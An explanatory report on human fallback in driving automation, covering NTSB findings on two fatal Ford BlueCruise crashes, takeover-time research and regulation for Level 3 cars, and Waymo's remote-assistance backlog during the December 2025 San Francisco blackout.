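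The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise. Both drivers had left it on, so the option didn't affect either crash, but switching it off removes a safeguard when drivers tend to pay less attention.

Speed mattered more. The Mach-E has a feature that reads speed limits from signs and maps and adjusts the car's cruising speed, but BlueCruise works without it. The Philadelphia driver almost certainly had it off, because she was going faster than it allows. Turning it on might not have helped much, since drivers can set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The limit was 45 mph, and at 65 mph she would have had only about half a second longer to see the Elantra. At 45 mph, the car's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to work.

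Hands-free mode also remained available in the work zone. Lane closures or very narrow lanes usually disable it, but a lower speed limit doesn't. BlueCruise's other mode, which requires hands on the wheel, works at up to 113 mph. That limit played no part in the crashes, but the NTSB called it "clearly excessive" because emergency braking isn't effective at such speeds.

Ford had nevertheless designed BlueCruise more carefully than some of its competitors' systems. It restricts hands-free driving to mapped highways and uses a camera to monitor the driver, whereas other makers had relied on sensing whether the driver was turning the wheel. Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, rated it favourably against other Level 2 systems.

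### How Ford learned of the crashes

Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff read a post by the driver on an owners' forum. It found out about the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the investigators. The car in Philadelphia had automatically called emergency services and reported that its airbags had deployed, but Ford's records of such calls don't include whether BlueCruise was on, so the company had no automatic way to connect the crash with the system.

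Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, has required makers to report serious crashes within 30 seconds of Level 2 use. But they have to report only the crashes they learn about, so a company that collects less data will have less to report. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. Tesla had learned of 83% of its incidents from data that its cars transmitted, while Ford had learned of at most two that way. So the difference doesn't show that Teslas crash more. The records also lack the number of miles people drove with each system on, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

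Makers also need to know what happened before a crash. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise computer failed to record the crash, and in Philadelphia it saved only the two seconds before impact. Police couldn't have established that BlueCruise was on in either car without Ford's help. The European Union requires new cars to record the status of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA had planned to propose similar requirements but dropped the plan in 2025.

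### What the investigators recommended

The NTSB asked Ford to redesign its driver monitoring to detect accumulated glances away from the road, to distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it, and to warn drivers sooner. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on while BlueCruise is in use and to set a smaller speed tolerance that accounts for traffic and road type. These recommendations apply to new vehicles, so they wouldn't fix cars people already own.

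The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that NHTSA require all new cars with Level 2 systems to have better driver monitoring, record data, and automatically notify the maker of crashes. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing such systems, including their maximum speeds. It also repeated an earlier call for technology that detects drunk drivers. Congress had ordered a rule on this by November 2024, but NHTSA missed the deadline.

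Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration". In a statement quoted by ArcaMax, a spokesperson said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor in the crashes. Nothing had broken, but the investigators criticized how Ford had designed the system. In the San Antonio crash, the drunk driver was in the other car.

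NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. It began investigating BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded the inquiry in January 2025 to cover 129,222 vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes*. Teslarati's *NHTSA dives deeper into Ford BlueCruise investigation* quotes the agency as aiming to evaluate "drivers' ability to respond to scenarios that exceed system limitations". That is the right test because the system's safety depends on the driver responding. By June 2025 the agency knew of four frontal collisions, including the two fatal ones, according to its *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) to Ford. NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending in March 2026, according to Shepardson, and said it would review the recommendations.

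### Uber in Tempe and Tesla's recall

In March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her more than five seconds before impact, but it kept reclassifying her and didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. It relied on a safety operator to intervene, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

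In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers might not prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and additional checks. Some updated cars crashed, and in April 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy was adequate. It later opened two investigations into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, one in October 2024 about crashes in poor visibility and one in October 2025 about traffic violations such as running red lights. The NTSB had recommended in 2020 that NHTSA evaluate Autopilot. In its March 2026 report, the NTSB still listed that recommendation as open but rated NHTSA's response so far as acceptable.

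### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Emergency braking and collision warnings reduce crashes, but there is little evidence that adding automated steering reduces them further. A 2024 IIHS study compared Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems to the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. After adjusting for factors such as headlight quality, it found no lower crash rate in the Level 2 cars. The cars were 2013 to 2019 models, so the result may not apply to newer hands-free systems.

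One plausible explanation is that drivers use the help to do other things. Several road studies have found that people handle their phones and screens more, and look away for longer, when a Level 2 system is on. This distraction could cancel out any benefit from steadier steering or fewer lapses in following distance, though the crash studies can't separate the two effects. In Associated Press' *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety* (2026), the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, describes the systems primarily as a convenience.

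Design affects how much drivers disengage. In another IIHS study, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% depending on the maker. Some systems hold the lane less precisely and let the driver share the steering, which keeps drivers more involved. The NTSB recommends encouraging engagement through this kind of design. But shared steering requires hands on the wheel, so hands-free systems have to rely more on the camera that monitors the driver.

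### The driver's share and the designer's

The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal blame, named each driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and the limits of Ford's technology as contributing factors. The case against both drivers is strong. The San Antonio driver had owned his car since it was new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, and he ignored the road despite two warnings in half a minute. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and going 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, which would have been dangerous in any car.

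Designers have to plan for how people behave. Ford told drivers in the manual to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but Bainbridge had explained four decades earlier why people can't sustain that kind of monitoring. Better instructions probably wouldn't help much. The NTSB didn't find unfamiliarity with the system to be a factor in these crashes or in its earlier Level 2 investigations, although it couldn't establish how well the Philadelphia driver knew BlueCruise.

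Ford's share of the responsibility seems larger in San Antonio. A sober man was using the car's own screen for its intended purpose, and software that was supposed to detect distraction classified him as attentive. Ford also knew that the car might not stop for a stationary vehicle at that speed. In Philadelphia, better monitoring might have detected the phone use, but a drunk driver might still not have reacted in time. A lower speed cap would have been more dependable there, because it would have given the driver and the car more time to react without requiring her to pay attention.

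Stricter monitoring would annoy some drivers, and some would stop using BlueCruise. On current evidence, those who stopped would mostly lose a convenience, and they would keep emergency braking, which works without BlueCruise. Their leaving would be a serious objection to stricter monitoring if partial automation clearly prevented crashes.

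## Eyes-off driving and the request to take over

BlueCruise drivers must watch the road, but people buy cars with conditional automation (Level 3) so that they can look away. A Level 3 driver can read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. She must then resume control without having followed the traffic, which is the cold start that Bainbridge described. The designer has to choose the time budget, meaning the time between the request and the moment she must be in control, and decide what the car does if she doesn't respond.

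### From the request to the first deliberate input

A takeover starts when the car meets or predicts a situation it can't handle, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or the motorway exit. It issues the request and keeps driving. The driver puts down whatever she is holding, looks up, and returns her hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. She then has to work out where the other vehicles are, how fast they are moving and what the car can't handle before she can choose a sensible action and carry it out.

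*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these transitions. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers commonly record that input when the steering wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. In simulator work by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers given 7 seconds to take over looked at the road after 0.9 seconds on average, touched the wheel after 1.8 seconds and made their first deliberate input after about 2.9 seconds.

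The review separates physical readiness from conscious control because the two behave differently. Drivers get their hands and feet back into position in about the same time in every situation, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. The time to the first deliberate input varies much more. Even that input doesn't prove the driver understands the scene. A startled driver can turn the wheel two degrees without checking the next lane, and the car's sensors would record a fast takeover.

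### How long takeovers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows how far a car travels in these times at 130 km/h, along with two common time budgets.

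| Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|
| 0.69 seconds (fastest average) | 25 metres |
| 2.72 seconds (overall average) | 98 metres |
| 7 seconds (common budget in experiments) | 253 metres |
| 10 seconds (Mercedes-Benz's budget) | 361 metres |
| 19.79 seconds (slowest average) | 715 metres |

The range is so wide partly because the studies required different things of drivers. In the slowest case, drivers saw a 60-second countdown and had no reason to hurry. In one of the fastest, which averaged 0.87 seconds, they only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared.

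Urgency had one of the largest effects on takeover time, which averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. Drivers with more time may check the mirrors or adjust their seat first, so takeover time reflects both how fast they can respond and how long they are willing to wait. A short takeover time can be a bad sign, because several experiments found that drivers with little time took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously.

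Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the influences. Its baseline is an urgent takeover in a Level 3 car with an audible request, no other traffic to consider, and a driver who is looking at something but not holding it. Each row below changes one condition from the baseline.

| Change from the baseline | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.15 seconds |
| Vibration added to the sound | 1.80 seconds |
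| No visual task | 1.95 seconds |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 seconds |
| No sound with the request | 2.66 seconds |
| A device in the driver's hand | 2.71 seconds |
| Low urgency | 3.43 seconds |

An experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016) shows the effect of traffic more closely. Young and older drivers travelled at 120 km/h in a simulator and had 7 seconds to take over. Some were talking on the phone when the request came. The review by Liang and colleagues reproduces the results.

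| Drivers | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Young, no other task | 2.58 seconds | 3.52 seconds |
| Young, phone conversation | 2.76 seconds | 3.66 seconds |
| Older, no other task | 2.41 seconds | 3.41 seconds |
| Older, phone conversation | 2.62 seconds | 3.56 seconds |

Heavy traffic added about a second in every group, while age and conversation made little difference. Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent effect of age. Older drivers react more slowly in simple tests, but they may drive more cautiously and become less absorbed in other activities.

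Drivers also took over about a second faster the second time than the first. Most of the experiments tested each person under several conditions, so their average times include many takeovers by drivers who had already practised. An owner whose car rarely requests a takeover may get the first urgent request months after buying it, and will probably take longer than those averages.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. The main road data in Liang and colleagues' review come from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. These took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the figure in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis. But the manufacturers were testing prototypes, usually with trained drivers who were supposed to watch the road, so an owner watching a film shouldn't expect to react as quickly. In simulators, nobody can get hurt, so participants may not hurry. Simulator studies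 are therefore more useful for learning what slows drivers down than for predicting how long a real takeover will take.

### Why the average is the wrong target

Takeover times have a right-skewed distribution, in which most drivers are somewhat faster than the average and a few are much slower. In one study in Liang and colleagues' review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their individual times followed a log-normal curve, which is right-skewed and often fits reaction times, the following shares of drivers would not yet have deliberately touched the controls when the time budget ran out.

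| Time budget | Drivers who have made no deliberate input |
|---|---|
| 4.33 seconds (the average) | 42% |
| 7 seconds | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 1.2% |

The situation in that study wasn't urgent, and drivers would probably have hurried if they had seen a hazard, so the true shares should be lower. But a driver who makes her first input just before the deadline has no time left to steer around anything. Designers therefore have to plan for the slowest drivers, and published averages give little information about them. Zhang and colleagues point out that collisions depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that averages leave out anyone who never responded. They conclude that their data can't establish a safe time budget.

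### Why more time helps only up to a point

Liang and colleagues' review lists 11 experiments that recommended a time budget, with recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Eight of them recommended the longest budget they had tested, or a longer one. The recommendations therefore reflect which budgets the researchers chose to test as well as what drivers need.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), also in the review, shows how drivers use extra time in a simulated car travelling at 60 km/h.

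| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2.07 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 2.98 seconds | 4.02 seconds |
| 11 seconds | 3.47 seconds | 7.53 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 3.08 seconds | 11.92 seconds |

Drivers given 7 seconds to take over instead of 3 had almost a second more before their first input and three seconds more to complete the manoeuvre. Beyond 11 seconds, they didn't use any of the extra time before taking control. Once drivers have understood the scene and have room to act, more time can't improve their response much.

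A request can also come too early. If the driver looks up and sees a clear road, she may take the request for a false alarm and return to her film. In a study of two-stage warnings, drivers paid more attention to their other task when the warnings were 9 seconds apart than when they were 7. Early requests also depend on detecting things far ahead, where the car's sensors are less reliable, so some will be false alarms.

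The review summarises all this as an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the time budget gets longer, level off and then slowly decline. The evidence is better for the levelling off than for the decline, which depends partly on what people find comfortable. In one study, older people preferred a 45-second budget to a 15-second one.

### An experiment at Delft

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) of Delft University of Technology tried to measure how much time drivers need after taking control. They put 57 people in a simulator with three large screens that showed a two-lane motorway. After ten minutes of practice, each person went through nine takeovers at 100 km/h, in traffic of 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre.

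While the car drove, the participant watched a blue box move around a display. In the hardest version of the task, the participant pressed a button whenever the box returned to the position it had held two steps earlier. After 30 to 60 seconds, the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" A crash blocked the lane 7 seconds (about 194 metres) ahead. The participant had to stop the task, move left, pass the crash and return to the right-hand lane. Afterwards, participants rated how satisfied they were and how worried they had been about an accident, and moved a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked.

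No participants crashed. In denser traffic, they braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. The memory task also reduced the safety margin and made them more worried, but had no clear effect on how hard they braked or steered.

The researchers subtracted each takeover time from 7 seconds to get the time left to manoeuvre, which they call the takeover buffer. Performance and satisfaction were best with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds and differed little between 5 and 6. The researchers interpret this as the point where extra time stops helping.

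However, the researchers never varied the buffer. Every request came 7 seconds before the crash, so a driver had 5 to 6 seconds left only if she had taken over within 1 to 2 seconds. Such drivers may have been more skilled, or faced an easier situation, and might have done well with less time. The experiment can't show that a longer buffer would make a slow driver's takeover as smooth as a fast driver's, and it couldn't test any buffer longer than 7 seconds.

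### Budgets that adapt to the driver

A fixed budget gives the same time to an alert driver on an empty road and a drowsy one in heavy traffic. An adaptive budget would use the formula

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

The car would predict the takeover time from the traffic, the driver's posture, where she is looking and perhaps her record in earlier takeovers. It would add a buffer to this prediction and issue the request that many seconds before the limit. With a 6-second buffer, a driver watching the road who was predicted to need 2 seconds would get 8, and one holding a tablet who was predicted to need 5 would get 11.

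In the Delft experiment, drivers who took longer to respond wanted larger budgets, though their preferred buffers varied much less. Liang and colleagues therefore propose adding 6.35 seconds when the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds when it is longer. Under this rule, a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while a slower driver with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A smooth formula would avoid this drop.

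On average, the rule's budgets were 13% closer to what drivers said they wanted than a fixed 7 seconds was. But most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 9 seconds might have done just as well, and the researchers didn't compare the rule with that. None of the participants drove with an adaptive budget. The case for adapting the budget is reasonable, but so far the evidence for it comes mainly from how much takeover times vary.

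Adaptation also works only if the car knows about the limit early enough. It can find a motorway exit on the map and give a driver who is slow to take over an earlier request, but it can't do this for debris that its sensors have only just detected. A car that can recognise a problem 250 metres ahead has 6.9 seconds at 130 km/h and 10 seconds at 90 km/h. If it predicts a slow takeover, it could reduce its speed in advance or ask the driver to put the tablet away. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld activities wherever takeovers can be urgent, which would reduce the time drivers need without any prediction.

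### What the car must do if nobody responds

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version capped the speed at 60 km/h, and amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h. The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and sets out what must happen after it begins.

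| Time after the request | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Immediately | A visual signal with a sound or vibration. Entertainment on the car's own screens stops, and the car keeps driving. |
| Within 4 seconds | The warning becomes stronger, with a vibration or another signal that the driver can feel. |
| After at least 10 seconds | If the driver hasn't taken over, the car turns on its hazard lights and starts to bring itself to a stop. |
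| Once stopped | The system switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car stays put until someone drives it. |

During this stop, called a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. The table shows the distance the car would cover if it held its speed for 10 seconds and then braked at that rate.

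| Speed | During the 10 seconds | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 metres | 35 metres | About 200 metres |
| 95 km/h | 264 metres | 87 metres | About 350 metres |
| 130 km/h | 361 metres | 163 metres | About 520 metres |

When the car knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the request early enough to stop before getting there. At 130 km/h that means at least half a kilometre ahead, unless the car slows down while it waits. When an event is unexpected, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, which may leave less than 10 seconds.

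The car has to cover that shortfall itself. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system operates, and it must brake hard or swerve if a collision is imminent, even during a takeover request. Ford didn't expect its emergency braking to do this for a stationary car at highway speed in the dark. Many simulator experiments, including the one at Delft, leave the driver to avoid the obstacle ahead. A driver who responds too slowly would hit it, but a car that met the regulation should stop in time.

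Stopping has its own risk, because the two Fords each hit a car that was stationary in a motorway lane. The regulation therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. If a lane change would be too dangerous, the car still stops in its lane.

The car must also check that the driver is able to respond. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, it must issue a takeover request. It also looks for signs such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. If it detects fewer than two of them in any 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue a takeover request. A driver who fell asleep could therefore go undetected for 30 seconds, then receive a warning for 15 and a takeover request for 10 before the car began to stop, which is acceptable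 only because the car can drive itself in the meantime.

The driver can end the request by taking hold of the wheel, provided the car confirms that she is looking at the road or the mirrors, or that her head is turned towards the driving task. A camera can't confirm that she has understood the traffic. The regulation forbids the car to switch from Level 3 to another mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed, so the driver doesn't have to work out which of those tasks are hers after a takeover. Emergency braking stays on after the system hands over control.

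### Air France 447

If a severe failure occurs, the regulation allows the car to begin stopping at once, without waiting 10 seconds. An aircraft can't stop, so when its automation fails, the crew has to fly it. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, and the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected without an advance request to take over. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against stalling. The captain was on a rest break, leaving two co-pilots on the flight deck.

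Within about two seconds, one of the pilots said he had the controls, and he then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the French investigators concluded the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

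By the measures used for cars, the co-pilot took over very quickly, and he then had more time than any Level 3 car gives its driver. He was physically ready almost at once, but he didn't understand what the aircraft was doing, and the instruments made it harder to find out. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It later stopped because the measured speed had dropped so low that the computers rejected the reading, and it started again when he correctly lowered the nose. The investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. A Level 3 car's owner will usually have had even less preparation for a sensor failure.

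A designer can include information about the problem in the request to take over. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers didn't take over faster when the request indicated where a hazard was, but noted that such requests could still improve the quality of takeovers. Duplicate equipment can also keep the system running after one part fails, which gives the driver time to prepare.

### Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

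Mercedes-Benz took this second approach with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that German authorities approved under Regulation 157 in December 2021. Cars with Drive Pilot had back-up steering, braking and power supplies, and used lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as well as cameras and radar. Liang and colleagues report in their Delft paper that the driver had 10 seconds to take over.

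Drive Pilot had a narrow operational design domain. At first it worked on German motorways at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant in traffic jams. In California and Nevada it worked at up to 40 mph on approved freeways, in daylight and clear weather. In 2025 Mercedes raised the German limit to 95 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car had to stay in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle.

These restrictions made takeovers easier. A car at 60 km/h needs far less road to wait for the driver and then stop, and the driver has less to work out when she looks up in a slow-moving queue. But they also meant that someone who mostly drove on clear motorways at 120 km/h could hardly ever use the system, even though the car still needed all the extra equipment.

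Mercedes paused Drive Pilot in January 2026 and left it out of the updated S-Class, its flagship saloon, citing low demand and high costs. Neither reason concerns crashes or failed takeovers, so the pause isn't evidence about whether the system was safe. It does suggest that too few buyers would pay for a car that let them look away only in slow traffic. A hands-free Level 2 system is cheaper to build and works on much more of a typical motorway trip.

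## Waymo's remote helpers in the San Francisco blackout

A Waymo robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so its human fallback is a remote helper, who may be thousands of miles away and handles requests from many cars in turn. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led so many cars to send requests at once that the helpers fell behind. Cars waited in the street for responses, and some got in the way of firefighters and an ambulance.

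### How a car asks for help

Remote assistance starts when the car's software finds a situation ambiguous, such as traffic cones in an unusual arrangement. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the helper sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. The car sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. The helper can answer it, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path around an obstacle. The software controls the steering and brakes throughout, checks the helper's advice against what its sensors detect, and can reject it.

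Senator Edward Markey published a letter from Waymo alongside one from Aurora (2026), a developer of driverless trucks. Waymo wrote that its remote helpers take seconds on average to answer a car's request, and that the car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. Helpers don't watch any car continuously, but return to a pool after each request and wait for the next. They therefore avoid the prolonged monitoring that Bainbridge thought people couldn't sustain, but the system depends on the car to detect when it needs help.

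A remote driver, by contrast, steers and brakes in real time over a video link, so delay is dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that 0.3 seconds can be too long. A car at 30 mph travels 4 metres in that time. Waymo's median one-way delay is 0.15 seconds for helpers in the United States and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. Delay matters less when a helper is answering a question about cones, because the car is still responsible for avoiding collisions. Tesla allows remote driving at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but in February 2026 it said it had used it only in training.

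Bad advice can still cause a dangerous manoeuvre. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a helper gave the car incorrect information. The car could have rejected the advice but didn't. Philip Koopman, a car-safety expert and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the helpers are drivers "in a very real sense". The school bus case supports him, at least where a car acts on an answer it can't check.

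### When stopping is a hazard

When a car can't or shouldn't continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition doesn't specify where the car must stop. A car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, as the two Ford crashes showed, and it may also block an ambulance. The danger also depends on how many cars stop, because drivers can usually get around one, but five at the same intersection can close it.

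The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he argues that a car may belong in Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not. Some of Waymo's cars waited at the intersection. Aurora's letter describes a safer design, in which a truck that gets no answer carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

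### 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 p.m., according to the utility's account in Smart Cities Dive (2025), although Waymo detected some dark traffic lights as early as noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Sometimes a car sent a helper a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer.

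The timeline below combines Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) with the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew to reach the substation finds a Waymo blocking traffic, and firefighters have to move it. |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
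| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume. |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo delays its arrival by 40 minutes. |
| 5:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time that day. |

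Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some news reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 62 manual retrievals. Ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, so the total doesn't measure how often Waymo's cars blocked a road.

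The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked a public transit vehicle, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. The city believes the true number of incidents was higher because its staff were too busy to report everything.

Waymo's telephone hotline for emergency services also failed. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city had seen the same problem six months earlier, during an emergency in June 2025. Dispatchers made five calls without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

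### Waymo's explanation and its critics

Waymo blamed the delays on the spike in confirmation requests. It had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment and said they had worked in smaller outages. Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* quotes a company email that also mentioned the outage's effect on local connectivity, but the later filing attributes the slow responses to the number of requests.

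Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo suspended it almost five hours after the outage began and about an hour after the surge in requests. Suspending earlier would probably have helped, but it couldn't have cleared the streets at once, because cars leaving the area still had to cross dark intersections. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, rejected the idea that the event was too unusual to plan for. "California loses power all the time," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

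Smith suspected that Waymo might also be poor at prioritizing requests. He had noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. If helpers answer requests in the order they arrive, they may advise a car that can't move because another Waymo is in front of it, while the car in front is still waiting for help. That would make delays longer than a shortage of helpers alone would. Smith was speculating, but Waymo later told the city that it had created a triage system for operational problems, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

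### Why the helpers fell behind

Suppose that 1,000 cars each request help once an hour, and that each request takes a helper 30 seconds. That makes 30,000 seconds of work per hour, enough to keep about 8 helpers busy on average. If the requests are independent, they spread out fairly evenly, so 17 helpers, about twice that number, could answer every car immediately more than 99% of the time.

A blackout causes many cars to send requests at the same time. If each car now sends ten requests per hour of driving, answering them promptly takes about 83 helpers. The 17 on duty can answer 2,040 requests an hour, which is enough to keep only 204 cars moving, so the other 796 are stopped at any given moment. The table assumes that cars stop when they send a request and can't resolve the question themselves.

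| Requests per car per hour of driving | Helpers needed on average | Cars stopped, with 17 helpers | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 42 | 592 | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 83 | 796 | 23 minutes |

At ten requests an hour, about half the fleet would be stopped within six minutes of the surge, leaving almost no time to call in more staff. Waymo's cars did better on 20 December, partly because they resolve most requests themselves.

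A company that plans for the average workload can become more vulnerable as it grows. With 10,000 cars each asking for help once an hour, it needs 83 helpers on average. When cars need help independently, the workload varies proportionally less in a larger fleet, so about 110 helpers, a third more than the average, would nearly always be enough. But if the company cut its staffing from double the average to that level, it would be far short in a blackout that affected the whole fleet, which would require 833 helpers. The company therefore has to plan for the largest event that could affect many cars at once, by keeping staff in reserve, reducing the number of requests or taking cars off the road.

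Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). If each of the 829 cars in the blackout area had made ten requests an hour, a hypothetical rate, they would have kept 69 helpers busy. Waymo hasn't published the actual rate.

### Letting cars proceed without asking

After the blackout, Waymo added a system that alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and ask for fewer confirmations. If this prevented nine in ten requests in the example, the number of helpers needed would fall from 83 to 8. Marking the area is much cheaper than keeping 75 more people on standby. It should also help cars that lose their connection, if they have already received the blackout information.

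But a confirmation can prevent the car from making an error. An intersection with dark signals isn't always a four-way stop, because a police officer may be directing traffic, as happened during the San Francisco outage. Other drivers may also fail to take turns. Waymo's count of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how safely its cars handle these situations without help, because the company didn't report how many of the crossings followed a confirmation.

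In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). There is no evidence that the blackout update caused this problem, but this kind of error becomes more dangerous when cars send fewer confirmation requests. If Waymo marked an area incorrectly, many cars could also make the same mistake at once.

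The deferral rule helps balance these risks if the harm from review includes the time a car spends blocking the road. Suppose a car is 99.9% likely to be right about crossing, and a mistake would do 10,000 units of harm, so the expected harm of going ahead is 10. Asking reduces the expected harm from a mistake to 2. If a short wait adds 1, the total is 3 and the car should ask. If a long wait at a busy intersection adds 50, the total is 52 and the car should proceed. A policy that takes the length of the queue into account would therefore be better than always asking or never asking. When a car is too uncertain to cross and the queue is long, it should pull over somewhere out of the way. Makers of coding agents face a similar choice when they reduce the number of approval prompts.

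The update also addresses only one cause of simultaneous requests for help. An earthquake could damage roads, scatter debris and leave people walking in the street, and cars might send requests about all of these at once. An alert based on the total number of requests would work even for causes the designers hadn't listed.

### What regulators have required since

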